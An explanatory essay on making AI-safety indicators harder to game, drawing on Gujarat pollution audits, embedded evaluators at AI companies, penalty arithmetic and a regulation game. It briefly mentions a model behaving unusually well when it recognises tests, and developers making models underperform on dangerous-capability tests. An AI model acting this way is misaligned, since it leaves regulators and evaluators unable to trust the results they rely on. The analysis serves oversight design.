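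Developers could also influence the estimate in ways that are harder to notice. An analyst might calculate the risk by multiplying five factors, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack and the chance that the model helps them past a particular obstacle. Lowering each factor by 30%, which may be well within the range of honest disagreement, would reduce the product to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its original value. Aircraft engineers can check many of their factors against test results and service records, but analysts have little evidence against which to check estimates for attacks that have never happened.

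For these reasons, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers not yet base release decisions directly on risk estimates. Developers would instead use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on whether a model has crossed them. An error in the risk estimate would still put the threshold in the wrong place. But the developer would have to defend the threshold before knowing how its next model would score, when it has less reason to favour a convenient answer.

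## Making indicators harder to game

AI developers produce most of the figures that officials use to judge them. Outsiders could do the measuring instead, but they may be no more reliable if the developer chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditors who don't depend on the firm

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so it could always hire someone more lenient. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors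 were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years in about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. Each of these factories had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

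Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, like the ambulance times that English services "corrected" to just under eight minutes. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from picking more honest auditors.

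The factories also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, enough to move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd in a normal distribution. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

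Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because without repeat measurements a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Repeating even 20% of readings can strongly deter falsification. If engineers choose readings independently, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of ten falsified readings.

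The reform added 21,000 rupees in fees per audit, plus the cost of the repeat visits. Those visits could reveal cheating because two engineers who sample the same pipe within a couple of weeks should get similar results. Two teams that evaluate the same AI model can honestly disagree, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of cheating.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had promised independent evaluation under an accord with the White House, but no regulator chose the evaluators or set their terms.

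Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more details. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

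METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to internal data, an outsider would have had little basis for questioning how Anthropic interpreted its indicator.

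METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day and lost much more to redaction. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of what it couldn't discuss, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the text.

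OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and says the company can ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access. It can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results.

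| | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Researchers, by lot | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | A central pool | METR's donors | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing |
| Who sees the full findings | The regulator | METR and Anthropic | Transluce, OpenAI and a board committee |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

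By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about access. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI of reducing the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that researchers at another group, Nightingale, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Sam Altman had earlier spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

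METR and Transluce earn no fee for a favourable verdict, so they have less reason to be lenient than Gujarat's auditors had under the old rules. But each AI company still decides which evaluators to invite back, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access may soften a finding without being asked. Commercial ties could also encourage leniency. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

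A regulator could copy Gujarat more closely by charging large developers a levy, using it to pay evaluators, and assigning the evaluators at random. The pool would be small, because few organisations can do this work and many of them have already partnered with the companies. Giving more evaluators deep access would also mean more people could leak sensitive information. Better information wouldn't be enough without penalties, either. Gujarat's factories had reason to cut pollution because the board could punish them for what the auditors found.

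### When cheating pays

As with an ignored safety plan, a developer that cares only about money compares its gain from cheating with the penalty it expects. If it gains *G* by reporting a false figure, and officials catch it with probability *p* and fine it *F*, it will report honestly when:

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *p* > *G*/*F*

The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is 3% of that turnover, or €300 million. If a false test result lets the developer launch a model early and earn an extra €200 million, officials need to catch more than two thirds of such cases to make cheating unprofitable. If they usually impose only half the maximum, the fine is €150 million, and cheating is still profitable even when they catch every case.

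Deterrence is easier if officials take away the gain as well as impose the fine. A cheating developer then keeps *G* only if it isn't caught, so the condition becomes *p* > *G*/(*G* + *F*), which is 40% in this example. The AI Office can also block a model from the market. If a six-month block would cost the developer €50 million a month, the total penalty doubles to €600 million, and under the original condition officials need to catch only a third of cases.

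Several weak checks can together make a strong one. If each independent check has a 20% chance of exposing the false figure, five of them have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵), which is just enough for a €300 million fine to deter a company from falsifying the figure for the €200 million gain. Five checks that all rely on the same company database would be much less effective, because one false entry could make all five miss the false figure.

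The AI Office began using its enforcement powers in August 2026 by sending formal requests for information. It reportedly has 36 evaluation staff, enough for six teams the size of METR's at Anthropic if they had no other work. An open letter of November 2026 warned that key duties under the Act depend on self-declaration.

A request for information doesn't solve that problem by itself, since the answer also comes from the developer. But it commits the developer to a specific account, which a whistleblower or an embedded evaluator may later contradict. The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading reply without proving that the model was unsafe, which is usually harder than proving that the reply was misleading.

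Legislators could save on inspectors by raising the fine instead. With a fine of €3 billion, officials would need to catch only 7% of cases to deter the €200 million gain. But officials will sometimes accuse an honest developer whose test went wrong. If this happens to 2% of honest developers, honest reporting costs an average of €6 million under the lower fine and €60 million under the higher one. Many start-ups couldn't pay the higher fine, so it would deter them no more than a fine just large enough to bankrupt them.

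### Choosing what to measure

Penalties for lying can make developers report an indicator accurately, but they can't fix a bad indicator. Manheim advises designers to agree on the goal first, because a measure based on incompatible goals is often worse than none. They should then work out how each thing they could measure affects the goal, and look for data more closely tied to it if the link is weak. Nutrition researchers, for example, can test for nutrients in people's bodies instead of asking what they ate. Designers also have to consider how people will respond to the measure, and decide how much expense, delay, complexity or unfairness to accept to make it harder to manipulate.

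For AI safeguards, this would mean measuring something closer to misuse, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards, instead of the hours a developer spends on testing. The new measure costs more, and it depends on the attackers' skill and effort, which someone has to keep roughly constant across developers.

Pairing an indicator with a second one can block the easiest way to game it. China's tests do this by limiting both how often a model answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer. A target for how quickly developers fix reported weaknesses also needs a second measure, such as how often the fixes fail. Suppose two developers each receive 100 reports. Developer A fixes each weakness within two days by blocking the exact wording of the attack, but outside testers get through again in 60 cases by changing a few words. Developer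 B takes ten days per fix, and only ten of its fixes fail. A does better on speed, but the failure rates show that B has done more for safety. Neither measure covers weaknesses that nobody has reported.

Using several tests can also reduce the role of luck. Averaging four tests with independent errors of the same size cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, this raises the expected true safety of a developer that scores 2 from 1 to 1.6. But averaging does not reduce errors that the tests share, and a model that recognises tests may behave unusually well in all four.

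Requiring a pass on every test prevents a good average from hiding one bad result, but it also fails more safe models by chance. If a safe model has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 77% chance of passing them all. The regulator can reduce these failures with larger samples, or by treating a single failure by a small margin as a reason for further review.

Fixed pass marks also may not reflect changes in how dangerous a model is. A developer whose safeguards block 75% of attacks may keep passing while its models become far more capable of harm. Campos and colleagues recommend linked risk and control indicators, which avoid this by tying the required safeguards to the model's abilities. In the earlier example, the tolerated risk was 10% a year, so safeguards had to block 75% of attempts for a model that would create a 40% risk without them. They would have to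 block 50% if the risk without safeguards were 20%, and 87.5% if it were 80%.

Linking required blocking to reported risk gives the developer a new reason to make its model underperform on the dangerous tasks, since reporting a risk of 40% instead of 80% lowers the requirement by 12.5 percentage points. A regulator can limit this by requiring the strictest safeguards for every new frontier model by default, and relaxing them only when outside testers have tried hard to draw out the dangerous ability and failed. Developers of harmless models would then have to pay for the testing or keep safeguards they don't need.

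### Secret tests and their cost

Manheim suggests keeping measures secret, choosing them at random, or choosing them only after people have done the work. An academic who doesn't know which measures a tenure committee will use has less reason to concentrate on one of them.

For AI, a regulator could publish a list of 20 dangers and draw four by lot for each test. A developer that prepared for only ten of the dangers would have about a 4% chance of having prepared for all four:

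(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) ≈ 0.043

A regulator could publish a list of 20 dangers and randomly choose four to examine. If it announced the four in advance, the developer could prepare for those and ignore the other 16. Because the choice is random, the developer has a reason to work on the whole list, and because the list is public, it still knows what the regulator might examine. This approach doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to list.

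Test questions are also hard to keep secret. When a tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The regulator must then either run the model on computers the developer can't monitor, which puts valuable weights in more places, or use each set of questions only once and pay experts to write more.

Manheim warns that secrecy can make a measure less fair and less trusted, and that the law sometimes requires transparency. A developer that fails a secret test can't easily find out whether its model or the test was at fault. It may also have been given harder questions than a competitor that passed. Outside researchers can't reproduce the result or check the questions for mistakes, so a bad test could stay in use for years.

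A regulator could give every developer the same questions in a given period and publish them afterwards. Developers could then contest mistakes, and researchers could rerun the test. However, published questions can't be reused, and a new set may be easier or harder than the last, which makes it difficult to tell whether models have improved. Including the same few secret questions in every set would make results easier to compare, though developers may eventually learn those too.

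### Inspections and revision dates

The developer in the earlier example can gain €200 million by cheating because a bad test result would delay its launch. Suppose instead that a bad result only leads to an inspection that costs the developer €2 million, while the fine for falsifying the result stays at €300 million. Officials then need to catch about 0.7% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable. If the inspection also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that causes the €200 million delay, the gain from cheating rises to €22 million and the required detection rate to about 7%, still far below the two thirds required when every bad result delays the launch.

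This is roughly how American nuclear regulators use their indicators. Firms report more honest figures but are under less pressure to improve them, so the approach works only if inspections can lead to real consequences. Regulators also have to inspect some developers whose figures look fine, because a cheating developer would report good figures. The AI Office could choose a few of these developers at random each year.

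An indicator can also stay in force after it has stopped tracking harm. Fixed revision dates address this, but the reviews can easily become a formality. A stricter version would let each target lapse after, say, two years unless officials published evidence that it still worked. Developers might then do nothing and wait for an unwelcome target to expire, or lobby hard every two years, so the regulator would need a replacement ready.

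A regulator that plans to make a target stricter can announce the future levels at the start. England did this with hospital waiting times by setting in advance a maximum wait that fell each year. Doing well in one year didn't make the next year's limit stricter, so hospitals had no reason to hold back as Soviet factory directors did. The disadvantage is that the regulator has to guess years ahead what developers will be able to achieve.

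### Which firms must meet the target

An indicator can reduce safety even if nobody games it, when the law applies it to the wrong firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two firms agree how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either firm drops out, both earn nothing.

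Here is a simplified version with an equal split of the revenue. The developer brings safety up to *d*, and the specialist raises it to a final level *s*. Customers pay more for safer products, so each firm receives revenue equal to *s*. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds:

developer's profit = *s* − *d*²

specialist's profit = *s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each firm does best by adding 0.5. Final safety is 1.0 and each firm earns 0.75.

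Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9, because the developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.9 however little the developer contributes. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist pays 0.81 to reach 0.9 alone and still makes a profit of 0.09, so it stays in business. The developer earns 0.90 at no cost, up from 0.75 before the requirement.

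| Rule | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer's model at least 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Model at least 0.6 and final product at least 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With suitable minimums for both firms, the product is safer and each firm earns more than it did without regulation. Neither firm would have met its minimum voluntarily, because it couldn't rely on the other to do the same, but the rule makes both commitments credible.

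A strict rule for the specialist alone would also raise safety in this example. If the final product had to reach 1.2, the developer would add only about 0.1, just enough for the specialist to break even and stay in business, and would take nearly all the profit. Laufer and colleagues similarly find that regulating specialists alone often lets the developer leave them with little profit.

They show that a weak rule for specialists can reduce safety across a wide range of settings, as long as, without the rule, the developer would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In their numerical example with one developer and three specialists, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialists lowers safety in two of the three fields.

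In the model, safety is a single number, firms know each other's costs, and penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply. In the simplest version, customers also pay more for every increase in safety. Laufer and colleagues extend the game to products that differ in performance as well as safety. No experiment has tested whether real developers cut their safety work in response to rules on their customers.

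The assumption about customers is weakest for catastrophic risks, because most of the victims would never have bought the product. If nobody pays for protection against bioweapons, the developer may invest nothing in it even without a rule, so a weak rule for specialists would have no investment to reduce. In the model, the specialist can also make up for whatever the developer leaves out. But a firm that builds a medical chatbot can only add filters to its own product. It can't stop a thief from stealing the weights of the developer's AI model. Even a strict target for specialists would do nothing about dangers like that, so a useful target has to apply to the developer.
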